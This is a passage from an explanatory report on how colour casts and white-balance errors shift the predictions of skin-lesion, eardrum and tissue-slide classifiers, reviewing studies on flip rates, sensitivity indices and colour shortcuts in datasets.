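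This explanation remains an inference. Scanoma's developers have not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether its melanoma images were pinker. The two networks also have different designs, and DeepDerm learned to separate all malignant growths from benign ones, while Scanoma predicts melanoma specifically. A cleaner experiment would train one network design on the same task with two image collections, one with pinker melanomas and one with pinker moles, and test whether making an image pinker shifted the two networks' predictions in opposite directions.

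Whatever the reason for the disagreement, no single tint is the safe choice for all classifiers. A lamp that makes one app miss melanomas could make another flag harmless lesions.

### How closely does the shift imitate a white-balance error?

DeGrave and colleagues compare their colour shift to the computations cameras use for white balance. The resemblance is only approximate, since the shift adds a constant instead of multiplying the channels, and the difference matters most in dark areas. In the CIELUV formula, u* is proportional to lightness, so a fixed offset of 20 in u* changes the chromaticity coordinate u′ by

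Δu′ = 20 / (13 L*)

This is about 0.031 at a lightness of 50 and about 0.062 at a lightness of 25. A real change in lighting would shift two surfaces of the same chromaticity equally, even if one were darker than the other.

The next table shows the effect of adding 20 to u* for the skin pixel from the earlier example and for a dark brown pixel of the same chromaticity. The last column shows the effect of a change of light that would alter the skin pixel by the same amount, with gains of about 1.25 for red, 0.88 for green and 0.95 for blue.

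| Pixel | Original RGB | CIELUV shift | Change of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, L* = 65 | 188, 149, 129 | 207, 140, 126 | 207, 140, 126 |
| Dark brown, L* = 25 | 72, 56, 47 | 92, 46, 44 | 81, 52, 46 |

The CIELUV shift makes the dark pixel much redder than the change of light does. Melanomas and their look-alikes are usually darker than the skin around them, so the shift tints the lesion more strongly than its surroundings. Some of a classifier's response could therefore come from this exaggerated tint, which a change of light would not cause.

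DeGrave's dissertation largely answers this objection by repeating the experiment with two other white-balance methods. One uses the colour space CIELAB and multiplies the standard colour values X, Y and Z, much as the von Kries model multiplies a camera's channels. The other uses a more recent model of how vision adapts to coloured light. DeGrave reports that the conclusions about colour did not depend on the method, and the largest change in an average score was between 0.13 and 0.18 in all three versions. The sensitivity therefore does not come only from CIELUV's arithmetic, though none of the three methods reproduces a particular camera's processing.

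The test could overstate ModelDerm's sensitivity to a wrong white balance. Before classifying an image, ModelDerm spreads out the values in each colour channel separately, based on their ranking from dark to bright. Multiplying a whole channel by one number does not change that ranking, so in principle this step would remove most of a simple white-balance error. It would not fully remove the test's CIELUV shift, which mixes the channels.

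DeGrave and colleagues also set the size of the shift by judgement, choosing a radius of 20 because the tints looked visible but plausible. The white-balance error in the earlier worked example moved the skin pixel by about 14 units, so a shift of 20 is a somewhat stronger cast. The researchers did not measure how often real photographs have a cast of this size, or photograph the same lesions under different lamps.

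### What an average change leaves out

The average score could fall by 0.17 because every image loses 0.17, or because one image in five loses 0.85 while the rest stay the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the first pattern would reverse the diagnosis only for images that began less than 0.17 above the threshold, while the second could reverse it for up to a fifth of all images.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel in an average, so a small average change doesn't prove that a classifier's scores are steady. If a tint raised half the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the average would not change. The figures are also hard to compare between classifiers, because one may give most lesions scores near 0 or 1 while another gives scores near the middle of the scale.

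The audit doesn't report how often the colour shifts changed a prediction, or the AUC on the shifted images. It shows that colour influences the scores and in which direction, but not how likely a different lamp is to change a patient's diagnosis.

### Would newer classifiers respond in the same way?

All five classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, and dermatology models have changed considerably since then. HMP Global Learning Network reports a study of 1,117 lesions in which an older type of network diagnosed 56.7 per cent correctly, 652 physicians averaged 65.9 per cent, and a newer foundation model (a large general model for skin images) reached 72.2 per cent. Yan, Li and Ge (2026) trained another such model, DermFM-Zero, on more than 4 million items combining images with other data.

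Training on images from many clinics and cameras could weaken the link between any one tint and a diagnosis. But better accuracy is not evidence that it has, because relying on tint can also raise accuracy when the test images come from the same sources as the training images.

Some recent work suggests that the skin around a lesion can still affect a classifier's prediction. *CAMEO* (2026) copies the lesion unchanged and repaints the surrounding skin in another tone. In one example, a comparison classifier's melanoma probability varied widely with the background, while that of a classifier trained to resist such changes barely changed. Because this method changes skin tone rather than lighting, it complements the CIELUV test. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) presents a generative model that can edit an image separately for camera white balance and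 for blood flow in the skin, two causes of pinkness that could not be separated in the 2023 counterfactuals.

*Dermatology AI audit* (2023), released that October, contains the original audit's generators and retrained SIIM-ISIC classifier, so other researchers can repeat the audit. A full audit of a new classifier would require a new generator and more of the dermatologists' time. The colour-shift test takes far less work, because it needs only a set of images and the classifier's scores before and after the shift.

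## How little colour change is enough to alter a skin diagnosis?

The colour change needed to alter a diagnosis depends largely on how close the lesion's score is to the threshold. The largest average effect in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues was a fall of 0.17 for a CIELUV shift of 20 units. If the score changes in proportion to the size of the shift, that is 0.0085 per unit. At that rate, a mole scoring 0.01 above the threshold would change class after a shift of just over 1 unit, which few people would notice, while a mole scoring 0.30 above it would need about 35 units.

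The smallest colour change that alters a diagnosis is a poor measure of a classifier as a whole. The share of lesions whose predicted class changes is more useful. Researchers have measured it by searching for colour changes that alter the prediction, by altering images at random and by photographing the same lesion again. Each method gives a percentage that measures something different, even though the figures look alike.

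### Searching for a colour that hides a melanoma

In *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Du-Harpur and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They then searched for small changes to an image's red, green and blue that would switch the network's prediction from melanoma to benign. They found such changes for 120 of 782 test images (15.35 per cent).

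Like Hosseini and Poovendran's search, this is an adversarial attack. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) reports that Du-Harpur and colleagues used two kinds of attack, changing the colour balance and rotating the image. Both changes can also happen by accident, so they are more relevant to a clinic than attacks on individual pixels.

The result shows that a harmful colour change exists for about one image in seven, but not how likely a camera is to produce it. The search covered only colour changes that made the classifier label a melanoma as benign, the more dangerous mistake, so it left out harmless moles that a tint would cause it to label as melanomas.

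Hosseini and Poovendran fooled a network for everyday pictures far more often than Du-Harpur and colleagues fooled a lesion classifier, but that doesn't mean lesion classifiers are more robust. Hosseini and Poovendran could shift hues by any amount and counted any wrong answer among ten classes, whereas Du-Harpur and colleagues allowed only small changes and counted one kind of error.

Retraining the network with random colour variation reduced the number of successful attacks from 120 to 80, or 10.23 per cent of the images. A drop of a third is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, although some of it could come from the slight differences between any two training runs. The improvement is modest compared with Afifi and Brown's result on raw photographs, where training with simulated white-balance errors recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. But they measured average accuracy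 under a fixed set of colour casts, which is an easier test than searching for whatever weaknesses remain after training.

Healio reports that the researchers found similar vulnerabilities after retraining on different data. It also reports that skin-cancer classifiers have varied in accuracy between photographs from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera. Du-Harpur and colleagues suggest that colour balance is part of the reason. But cameras also differ in sharpness, resolution and processing, so the comparison can't show how much of the variation is due to colour balance.

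### Altering five properties at random

To estimate how often ordinary variation would change a diagnosis, an experiment has to choose alterations at random rather than pick the worst ones. Vannucci, Coppolecchia and Siciliano (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI*, did this with HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopy images. They kept the 6,227 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and trained a DenseNet-121 network to distinguish melanoma from all other diagnoses. These include basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, so a non-melanoma result does not mean that a lesion is harmless.

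They then took 935 images held back from training. A program made 1,792 versions of each image, applying random changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness, saturation and hue together. This produced 1,675,520 predictions.

Since all five properties varied at once, the researchers needed a way to divide the resulting changes in score between them. They used Sobol indices, which express each property's influence as a share of the score's variance. Let Y be the predicted probability of melanoma, X_i the property of interest and X_~i the other four. The first-order index is

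S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

and the total-order index is

S_Ti = E[V(Y | X_~i)] / V(Y)

where E is an average and V a variance. To find the first-order index for hue, fix the hue, average the score over all values of the other four properties, and repeat for other hues. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. For the total-order index, fix the other four properties, measure how much the score varies as hue alone changes, and average that variance over all settings of the other four.

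The two indices differ when properties interact. Suppose the score were 0.5 + 0.1 × h × b, where hue h and brightness b each take the value −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average score over both brightness values is 0.5 for either hue, so the first-order index for hue is 0. But at a fixed brightness, changing the hue moves the score by 0.2. The total-order index is 1 for both hue and brightness. Total-order indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction counts towards every property involved.

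The estimation method uses 1,792 versions, in seven sets of 256. The program draws two sets of random settings, then makes five mixed sets by copying the first set and replacing one property with its values from the second. The mixed set with replaced hues differs from the first set only in hue, so comparing their scores gives hue's total-order index. It shares only hue with the second set, so comparing its scores with that set's gives hue's first-order index.

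The table gives the averages over the 935 images:

| Property | Range | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | ±0.1 of the colour circle | 0.381 | 0.524 |
| Brightness | ±50% | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| Saturation | ±50% | 0.113 | 0.195 |
| Contrast | ±20% | 0.065 | 0.110 |
| Sharpness | ±20% | 0.009 | 0.022 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.81, so about four-fifths of the variance came from properties acting separately and the rest from interactions. Hue had the largest index for both melanomas (0.573) and other lesions (0.512), and hue and brightness ranked highest in both sexes and across age groups and body sites. Hue's total-order index varied considerably between images (standard deviation 0.215), so brightness probably mattered more than hue for a fair number of lesions.

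A Sobol index measures a property's share of the variation in the score, so it can be large even when the score barely changes. To measure the size of the effect, Vannucci and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which split each change in score between the properties that caused it. On average, hue accounted for a change of 0.052 in the melanoma probability, brightness for 0.036 and saturation for 0.024. Among melanomas, the figure for hue was 0.066. The Shapley values rank the properties in the same order as the Sobol indices, but they came from a simpler model fitted to the same altered images, so the agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence.

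### Would hue still come first with other ranges?

The ranking depends on how far the experiment allowed each property to vary. If a property's effect is roughly linear, its contribution to the variance grows with the square of its range. Halving the hue range would then cut hue's first-order contribution from 0.381 to about 0.095 on the original scale, below both brightness and saturation. Widening the contrast range from ±20 to ±50 per cent would raise contrast's contribution from 0.065 to about 0.41, slightly above hue's original 0.381. These estimates are rough and ignore interactions, but they show that the experiment cannot establish hue as the most important property in general.

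The hue range was also wide. Vannucci and colleagues describe it as ±10 per cent, following the usual practice in colour augmentation, which is 36 degrees of the colour circle in each direction. Rotating the skin pixel from the earlier examples, (188, 149, 129), by 36 degrees gives a khaki, (188, 184, 129), in one direction and a mauve pink, (188, 129, 144), in the other. The wrong white balance in the worked example turned the hue of skin by only about 4 degrees. A range that is useful for varying training images can be much too wide for simulating clinic lighting.

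Brightening an image can also change its colour. Brightening the skin pixel by 50 per cent would raise its red value to 282, but the file caps values at 255. The pixel becomes about (255, 224, 194), which is paler and yellower than the original as well as brighter. Some of the effect attributed to brightness may therefore come from this change in colour.

Training choices probably influenced the order too. The network trained on images with random flips, rotations, zooms and contrast changes of up to 20 per cent, but no random changes in hue, saturation or brightness. Contrast, the only one of the five tested properties varied during training, had a low index. The images were also only 128 pixels wide and high, which removes fine structure and may have made the network more dependent on colour.

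### Why did one version in seven change class?

At a threshold of 0.5, 14.2 per cent of the altered versions received a different class from the original. This flip rate was 19.9 per cent for melanomas and 12.7 per cent for other lesions. All five properties varied together, and there is no separate flip rate for hue. Multiplying 14.2 per cent by hue's share of the variance would not give one, because the class flips only if the score crosses the threshold.

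When Vannucci and colleagues changed only the hue of a melanoma image, its score went from 0.85 at one end of the hue range to 0.58 at the other. The network became much less confident but still classified the image as melanoma throughout. If the score changed evenly with hue, it moved by about 0.004 per degree. A melanoma that started at 0.52 and responded in the same way would have changed class after a rotation of about 5 degrees, which is close to the hue shift that the wrong white balance causes on skin.

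Many of the melanomas probably started near the threshold. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, was 0.290. The network would get the same score if it gave every melanoma a probability of about 0.46. This supports the researchers' explanation that melanoma predictions flipped more often because melanomas tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

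The flip rate partly reflects a weak classifier. The network's AUC on unaltered images was 0.72, and its overall Brier score was 0.176. The separate scores for the two groups imply that about 21 per cent of the test images were melanomas. A program that ignored the images and gave every lesion a 0.21 probability of melanoma would have scored slightly better, at about 0.17. A more accurate network might give more decisive scores and flip less often, even if colour moved its scores just as far.

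The evidence from Vannucci and colleagues supports their conclusion that colour changes confuse the network, but not their conclusion that it is an expert on shape. They never altered the shape of a lesion, and an AUC of 0.72 is too low to suggest expertise.

### Photographing the same lesion again

Programmed changes may not match those that real cameras produce. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) instead used several photographs of the same lesion from the same visit. The study's networks, which separated melanomas from moles, did at least as well as dermatologists on standard test sets. The results below are for the version trained on all the study's images, which averages the predictions of five networks.

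One test set came from consecutive cases that a veterans' hospital in San Francisco had referred to dermatologists for remote diagnosis. Of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph, 24 (30 per cent) received different classes in different photographs, some of which looked very alike to the human eye. With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 40 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure covers all causes together. Clinics typically photograph a lesion from several angles and at different magnifications, sometimes with a dermoscope and sometimes without. Young and colleagues did not measure how much colour differed between the photographs, so it could account for most of the disagreements or almost none.

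Two photographs from one visit probably share the same room lighting, which should keep colour differences small. The camera's automatic white balance may still change between them, because it can estimate the light differently for a close-up full of skin than for a wider view that includes a white sheet. Photographs from different clinics would vary more in colour, but this test did not cover them.

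In a separate experiment, Young and colleagues used a program to rotate single photographs, flip them horizontally, and change their brightness and contrast. These changes produced wrong predictions for 6.5 to 22 per cent of lesions, depending on the test set. That range does not measure colour sensitivity either, because the alterations did not include hue or white balance, and rotating or flipping a picture does not change its colours.

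Across three test sets, the median change in melanoma probability was only 0.014. Yet in the set from the veterans' hospital, 16 of 101 lesions (15.8 per cent) crossed the threshold of 0.209 in at least one altered version. The researchers had chosen that threshold so that the network would catch as many melanomas as dermatologists did. A small change is enough to reclassify any lesion that scores close to it. Individual lesions often changed class under several unrelated alterations, so a lesion that changes class under a tint may be a borderline case that would also have changed after a rotation.

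These networks were trained on images with random rotations and changes in brightness and contrast, but this did not make their predictions immune to such changes. Young and colleagues suggest that training can cover only some of the endless ways to transform an image. They also averaged the predictions for several altered copies of each test image, but this did not improve the AUC.

Public image collections may not show the full problem. Young and colleagues describe the images in the ISIC archive, which includes HAM10000, as manually selected and colour-adjusted. A network trained on these images is therefore exposed to fewer colour casts than occur in a clinic. Tests that add artificial colour changes to them represent real lighting only as well as those changes imitate it.

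### Why similar percentages can't be compared

The experiments count changes in different ways:

| Experiment | Source of variation | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du-Harpur and colleagues | Red, green and blue changes found by search | Images with at least one change that turns melanoma into benign | 15.35% of images |
| Vannucci and colleagues | Five properties varied at random | Altered versions with a new class | 14.2% of versions |
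| Young and colleagues, altered images | Rotation, flips, brightness and contrast | Lesions with a wrong prediction caused by an alteration | 6.5–22% of lesions |
| Young and colleagues, repeated photographs | Angle, magnification and anything else that differed | Lesions whose photographs received different classes | 30% of lesions |

The figures of 15.35 and 14.2 per cent are close only by coincidence, because they count changes differently. An image whose predicted diagnosis changes in just one of 1,792 versions counts fully in a worst-case search but adds almost nothing to an average over versions.

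We can estimate the size of this effect from the Gini index, which the study by Vannucci and colleagues also reports. For two classes, the index is normally 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of an image's versions that changed class. The average index would be 0 if a few images had changed class in every version and the others never had, and 0.244 if every image had changed class in 14.2 per cent of its versions. The reported average was 0.183, so the changes were spread over many images.

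The two averages also set a minimum for the share of images that flipped at least once. Since the average of p is 0.142 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.183 / 2 = 0.0915, the average of p² is 0.142 − 0.0915 = 0.0505. The share is at least the squared average of p divided by the average of p², which is 0.0202 / 0.0505, or 40 per cent. Counting images instead of versions would therefore raise the result from 14.2 to at least 40 per cent for the same network and pictures.

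The average over versions is more relevant to a patient who has one photograph taken, provided the random changes resemble real ones. The worst case matters more to someone checking whether a classifier could fail under some plausible lamp.

### Have researchers tested current models?

A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled white-balance test of a dermatology foundation model, or of a vision–language model given skin images. Recent evaluations have focused on other differences between patients and clinics. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested two dermatology foundation models, DermLIP and MONET, on collections that differ in skin tone and in the mix of diseases. It compared photographs of different people, so its results can't isolate the effect of a tint.

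The effect of colour is harder to isolate in vision–language models because the text accompanying an image can also influence the answer. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) compares results with and without the clinical text that precedes an image. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's sensitivity fell from 60.4 to 58.8 per cent when the text was removed, and its specificity, the share of negative cases it classified correctly, rose from 65.4 to 68.1 per cent. These differences are within the margin of error, but a colour test would still need to use the same text with every version of an image.

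*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a test of whether blue and purple skin markings influence how vision–language models judge lesions. The researchers generated images of plain skin in several tones, added the markings by program, and found that they did. But the markings are small coloured objects that change only part of the image, and a model could respond strongly to them while ignoring a slight tint over the whole image.

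The closest recent test of how colour affects a skin classifier is in *CAMEO*, which repainted the skin around the lesion. On images with new backgrounds, a version trained with replaced backgrounds scored 0.810, while two versions trained with altered lesions scored 0.792. The gap is small, but it suggests that a network can learn to tolerate changes in the lesion and remain sensitive to the skin around it. Neither kind of training imitates a wrong white balance, which tints the lesion and the surrounding skin together.

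## Why does colour predict the diagnosis in medical datasets?

Classifiers respond to tints largely because colour was correlated with diagnosis in their training images. Part of that correlation comes from the disease, as when inflammation reddens the skin. The rest comes from how people chose, photographed and processed the images, and this part may disappear or reverse in images from another clinic.

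### Four routes from label to colour

A diagnosis and a colour can become linked in four ways:

1. The disease changes the colour. Melanomas often contain darker pigment, and inflamed tissue holds more blood. On H&E slides, malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so take up more haematoxylin, which can make a whole image bluer or darker, as Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi explain in *Beyond Morphology* (2026).
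2. Clinics photograph diseased and healthy cases with different equipment. A cancer hospital may supply most of the malignant images and a general clinic most of the harmless ones, each with its own lamp, camera or stain.
3. The patients differ. People with a disease may be older than people without it, or have a different skin tone. In tissue collections, some healthy samples may even come from another organ. *Deep Multi-Resolution Dictionary Learning for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021) reports that the normal classes of NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a widely used set of bowel-cancer images, include extra tissue from stomach operations.
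4. Someone processes the files differently by class. Stronger compression or a faulty colour correction in one class leaves a trace that predicts the label.

Colour is a sign of disease only when the disease itself causes the colour change. When colour is linked to the diagnosis through differences in equipment, patients or file processing, it is a shortcut. Training a network to depend on such a feature is called shortcut learning. Ordinary testing usually misses the problem because the shortcut also works on test images from the same collection.

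Differences between patients are a borderline case. Melanoma is rare in children, so signs of a patient's age help predict it at any clinic with a similar mix of patients. But these signs aren't evidence about the particular mole, and a classifier that relies on them will do worst on unusual patients, such as a child with melanoma.

### How far can a tint move a prediction?

Suppose that one number, x, measures how pink an image is. In both healthy and diseased cases it follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same standard deviation, but the diseased average is d standard deviations higher. Pick one diseased and one healthy image at random. In units of the standard deviation, the difference between their values has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The diseased image is therefore the pinker of the two with probability

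AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Classes one standard deviation apart give an AUC of 0.76. An AUC of 0.89 needs a gap of about 1.73 standard deviations.

Now suppose that a classifier uses x as well as possible, and that healthy and diseased cases are equally common. If x counts standard deviations above the healthy average, the probability of disease, p, follows

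ln(p / (1 − p)) = d × (x − d/2)

An image halfway between the two averages gets 50 per cent. With d = 1, a colour cast that adds half a standard deviation to x raises the right-hand side from 0 to 0.5, and p rises to 62 per cent. With d = 1.73, the same cast raises p to 70 per cent. A cast can therefore distort the classifier's predictions more when colour predicted the label better in training.

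When d = 1, a cast that affects every image changes the predicted class of about 17 per cent of them if the threshold stays at 50 per cent. The classifier labels 50 per cent of healthy cases as diseased, up from 31 per cent, and misses 16 per cent of diseased cases, down from 31 per cent. Accuracy falls only from 69 to 67 per cent, and AUC does not change.

A real network also uses shape and texture. If those signs are independent of colour within each class, their contributions add to the right-hand side, and the cast still shifts the total by 0.5. A lesion's predicted probability of 90 per cent would rise to 94 per cent, or fall to 85 per cent under the opposite tint. The cast changes the probability most when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

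The effect of a colour cast also depends on how much colour varies across the training images, because the formula expresses the cast relative to that variation. If the colours are nearly uniform, even a faint tint can amount to half a standard deviation. A network trained on standardised photographs could therefore react more strongly to a small cast than one trained on more varied photographs, even if colour predicted the label equally well in both collections.

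### Why do networks learn colour early?

Most networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error on the training images. The simplest case is logistic regression, which gives every pixel value a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability. If all the weights start at zero and the two classes are equally common, the first step changes them by

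Δw = (η / 4) × (average diseased image − average healthy image)

where η is the step size. If diseased images are redder on average, red gets a positive weight at every pixel. The irregular border of a melanoma lies in a different place in each photograph, so it mostly disappears from the average image. An overall tint survives the averaging.

Deep networks also learn simpler statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. The networks first classified images by their means and covariances (how pixel values vary together), and used more complex statistics only later. The same was true of networks pretrained on ImageNet, as many medical classifiers are. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) goes through the mathematics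 for a single artificial neuron, whose decision boundary depends first on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which researchers edited images of one class so that their simple statistics, such as means and covariances, matched those of another. Early in training, networks treated the edited images as members of the other class. None of these experiments isolated colour, since means and covariances also describe brightness and rough layout, but these statistics do capture a tint over the whole image.

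A network that learns to use colour early in training may not still depend on it at the end. The 2024 experiments also used artificial images that shared only simple statistics with the real ones, and networks that did well on them early in training lost this ability later. The finished network probably depends more on colour when colour predicts the labels well. In logistic regression, each image changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the current prediction. A diseased image that already scores 0.9 because of its colour has only a fifth of the effect of one that scores 0.5. If colour alone is enough to classify most of the training images correctly, further training does little to make the model learn subtler signs.

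### Ear photographs from three countries

A colour-only classifier is a simple model that is given colour statistics and no information about shape. Its score measures how well colour predicts the label in a dataset. A high score is not enough to determine how colour became linked to the label, or whether a neural network trained on the same images uses that link.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, built colour-only classifiers for photographs of the eardrum. They used public collections from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye, and divided the images into normal and abnormal. One logistic regression received six numbers per image, the mean and standard deviation of hue, saturation and value. Another received only the standard deviation of saturation, which is high when an image contains both vivid and greyish areas. The table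 gives the AUCs:

| Colour statistics | Trained on | Same collection | Chile | Ohio | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Chile | 0.91 | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| All six | Ohio | 0.92 | 0.66 | – | 0.67 |
| All six | Türkiye | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.81 | – |
| Saturation spread | Chile | 0.89 | – | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Saturation spread | Ohio | 0.86 | 0.85 | – | 0.66 |
| Saturation spread | Türkiye | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |

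The model in the last row was near chance in Türkiye, but did as well in Chile and Ohio as the models trained on stronger data. This is because a logistic regression with one input can only rank images by that input, upwards or downwards, and AUC depends only on the ranking, so training affects the AUC only by setting the direction. The 0.87 therefore describes the Ohio photographs more than any model. It means that a randomly chosen abnormal image there has a wider saturation spread than a randomly chosen normal one 87 per cent of the time.

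The link is also stronger in Türkiye than the 0.52 suggests. That figure comes from a test set of only 172 images, while the models from Chile and Ohio scored 0.66 on the whole Türkiye collection. By the Gaussian formula, the classes are about 0.6 standard deviations apart in Türkiye and 1.6 in Ohio. Abnormal ears had a wider spread than normal ears in all three collections.

Xu and colleagues attribute the link between colour and diagnosis to lighting and camera settings. There is good evidence that people in Ohio photographed normal and abnormal eardrums differently. Xu and colleagues found one cluster of 117 similar-looking images that were all normal, and another of 90 that mostly showed effusion (fluid behind the eardrum). Normal images usually included the whole eardrum, while abnormal ones often showed only part of it. Framing alone can change the spread of saturation values, because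 it changes how much of the ear canal is in view.

They also trained four neural networks on images with a black ellipse over the eardrum. Even with the largest ellipse, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 in Ohio and 0.93 to 0.97 in Chile, but only 0.45 to 0.59 in Türkiye. The Ohio result is stronger evidence that the networks used cues other than the disease, because every abnormal case there was an effusion, which lies behind the part that the ellipse covered. In a close-up, though, some of the eardrum may have remained visible around the ellipse.

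Saturation spread could still partly reflect real disease. A third of Chile's abnormal images show earwax, which is brown or yellow and stands out against a pale eardrum. Another third show myringosclerosis, scarring that leaves white patches. Fluid can turn the eardrum amber. Any of these could make an image's colours less even. The weaker link in Türkiye fits this explanation, because a third of the abnormal images there show acute infection, which may redden the eardrum more uniformly.

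Testing a model on another hospital's images usually exposes a shortcut. Here the test could not distinguish a real sign from a shared habit of photography, because both would carry over from Chile to Ohio. Xu and colleagues warn that external validation may not be reliable when collections share a bias. The six-number models behaved more like ordinary shortcut learners. The Chilean model scored 0.91 on images from Chile but 0.76 on those from Ohio, where saturation spread alone scored 0.87, so the model must have learned associations peculiar to Chile from the other five numbers. For example, darker images were more likely to be abnormal in Chile, while brightness had no clear effect in Türkiye once the model accounted for the other statistics.

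The masked networks also transferred poorly, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.76 from Chile to Ohio and 0.33 to 0.54 in the other direction. What they learned from the margins of the pictures was largely specific to one collection, whereas saturation spread was related to the diagnosis in the same way in every collection. Saturation spread may therefore reflect a real sign inside the eardrum. Measuring it separately inside and outside the eardrum would help to test this, and photographing the same ears with several instruments would be a better test.

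In the Chilean collection, 61 per cent of the pictures were near-duplicates, and 52 per cent of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. This probably did little to raise the model's AUC of 0.89, because a model with one input cannot memorise pictures. But the 160 test images show fewer than 160 distinct ears, so the true margin of error is wider than the reported range of 0.83 to 0.95.

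### Can colour alone detect cancer in tissue?

Kheiri and colleagues asked the same question about H&E images of bowel, breast and lung tissue. They summarised each image in three ways: by the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each colour channel, by a histogram of red, green and blue, and by a histogram of hue, saturation and value. Four standard types of classifier then used each summary, giving twelve results per task. The table shows their range in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the separate classes:

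| Task | Chance | Twelve results |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel (PathMNIST), normal or abnormal | 50% | 69–87% |
| Bowel (PathMNIST), nine tissue types | 11% | 57–74% |
| Breast (IDC), cancer or normal | 50% | 72–85% |
| Lung (LungHist700), benign or two cancers | 33% | 33–79% |
| Breast (BreakHis), benign or malignant, 40× | 50% | 53–77% |
| Breast (BreakHis), benign or malignant, 100× | 50% | 67–89% |
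| Breast (BreakHis), benign or malignant, 200× | 50% | 30–39% |
| Breast (BreakHis), four cancer subtypes | 25% | 20–38% |

The headline figures of 87 and 89 per cent somewhat overstate performance because they are the best of twelve attempts, but most of the two-class results are still well above chance. Kheiri and colleagues conclude that colour carries a diagnostic signal of its own and could serve as a cheap first screening. The weak results for cancer subtypes fit a biological explanation, because the subtypes take up dye similarly and differ mainly in how their cells are arranged.

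The results at 200× are hard to explain. With two classes, a useless feature would score about 50 per cent, but the classifier scored 35 per cent, so reversing its answers would give 65 per cent. Kheiri and colleagues describe the results as close to random chance and suggest that fine structure matters more than overall colour at high magnification. But magnification has little effect on a slide's dye, so a fall from 89 to 39 per cent between 100× and 200× would be surprising on biological grounds.

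One possible cause is how the researchers divided the images, which *Beyond Morphology* does not describe. BreakHis has thousands of images but only 82 patients. If a fifth of the patients formed the test set, it would contain about 16 people, and the images from one person probably share a stain. In the extreme case where each patient's images were either all classified correctly or all misclassified, luck alone could produce scores from roughly 25 to 75 per cent. The agreement between the twelve results would not rule out luck, because they would all share the same test patients. Luck could then also partly explain the 89 per cent at 100×.

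If the researchers instead split the images without regard to patients, the same people would appear in both the training and test sets. A colour-only classifier could then score well by recognising a patient's slide, but it should not score far below chance.

A mistake in the table is also plausible. For the four subtypes, eleven of the twelve results at 200× are identical to those at 100×, and the other differs by one point. The two-class results at 200× would look ordinary for a four-class task. Whichever explanation is right, the figures are poor evidence that magnification controls how useful colour is.

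The 87 per cent for bowel tissue also needs caution because of how Kheiri and colleagues grouped nine tissue types into two classes. They counted fat, mucus, muscle, healthy bowel lining and empty background as normal, and debris, immune cells, the connective tissue around a tumour and the tumour itself as abnormal. A classifier can get many images right by recognising fat or bare glass, which is little evidence that it can find cancer.

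### Faults in the bowel images

PathMNIST comes from NCT-CRC-HE-100K, which contains 100,000 small images from 86 slides. The test set has another 7,180 images from 50 other patients. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) found that colour and file quality in these images varied with tissue type.

A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, received only the average red, green and blue of each image. It chose the correct tissue type out of nine for 53.8 per cent of the test images, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. With a histogram of 16 intervals per colour channel, its accuracy rose to 82.2 per cent. Using the histogram, it was right for 100 per cent of background images, 94 per cent of fat and 90 per cent of tumour tissue, but only 55 per cent of muscle and 46 per cent of the connective tissue around tumours.

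Some of the differences came from file processing. Many images had been JPEG-compressed before they were stored in the collection's uncompressed format, and the compression damaged images of fat and background much more than those of debris and healthy bowel lining. Almost half of the debris images in the test set had an unnatural blue tint. Ignatov and Malivenko suspect that the makers' colour correction pushed blue values above 255, the highest the file can store, and that saving the file reduced them to 255.

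Kheiri and colleagues interpret the success of colour on these images biologically: different tissues have different chemistry and take up the dyes differently. Ignatov and Malivenko emphasise the processing. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, provide a way to weigh the two, because they also analysed a version of the images from before the colour correction. They took a sample of 13,500 and compared several methods of stain normalisation, which recolours slides to match a common standard. For each version they trained a colour-only logistic regression and an EfficientNet-B0 network. The table gives the accuracies for four of the eight versions:

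| Version of the images | Colour statistics only | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| Macenko normalisation | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Reinhard normalisation | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Greyscale | 60.4% | 89.5% |

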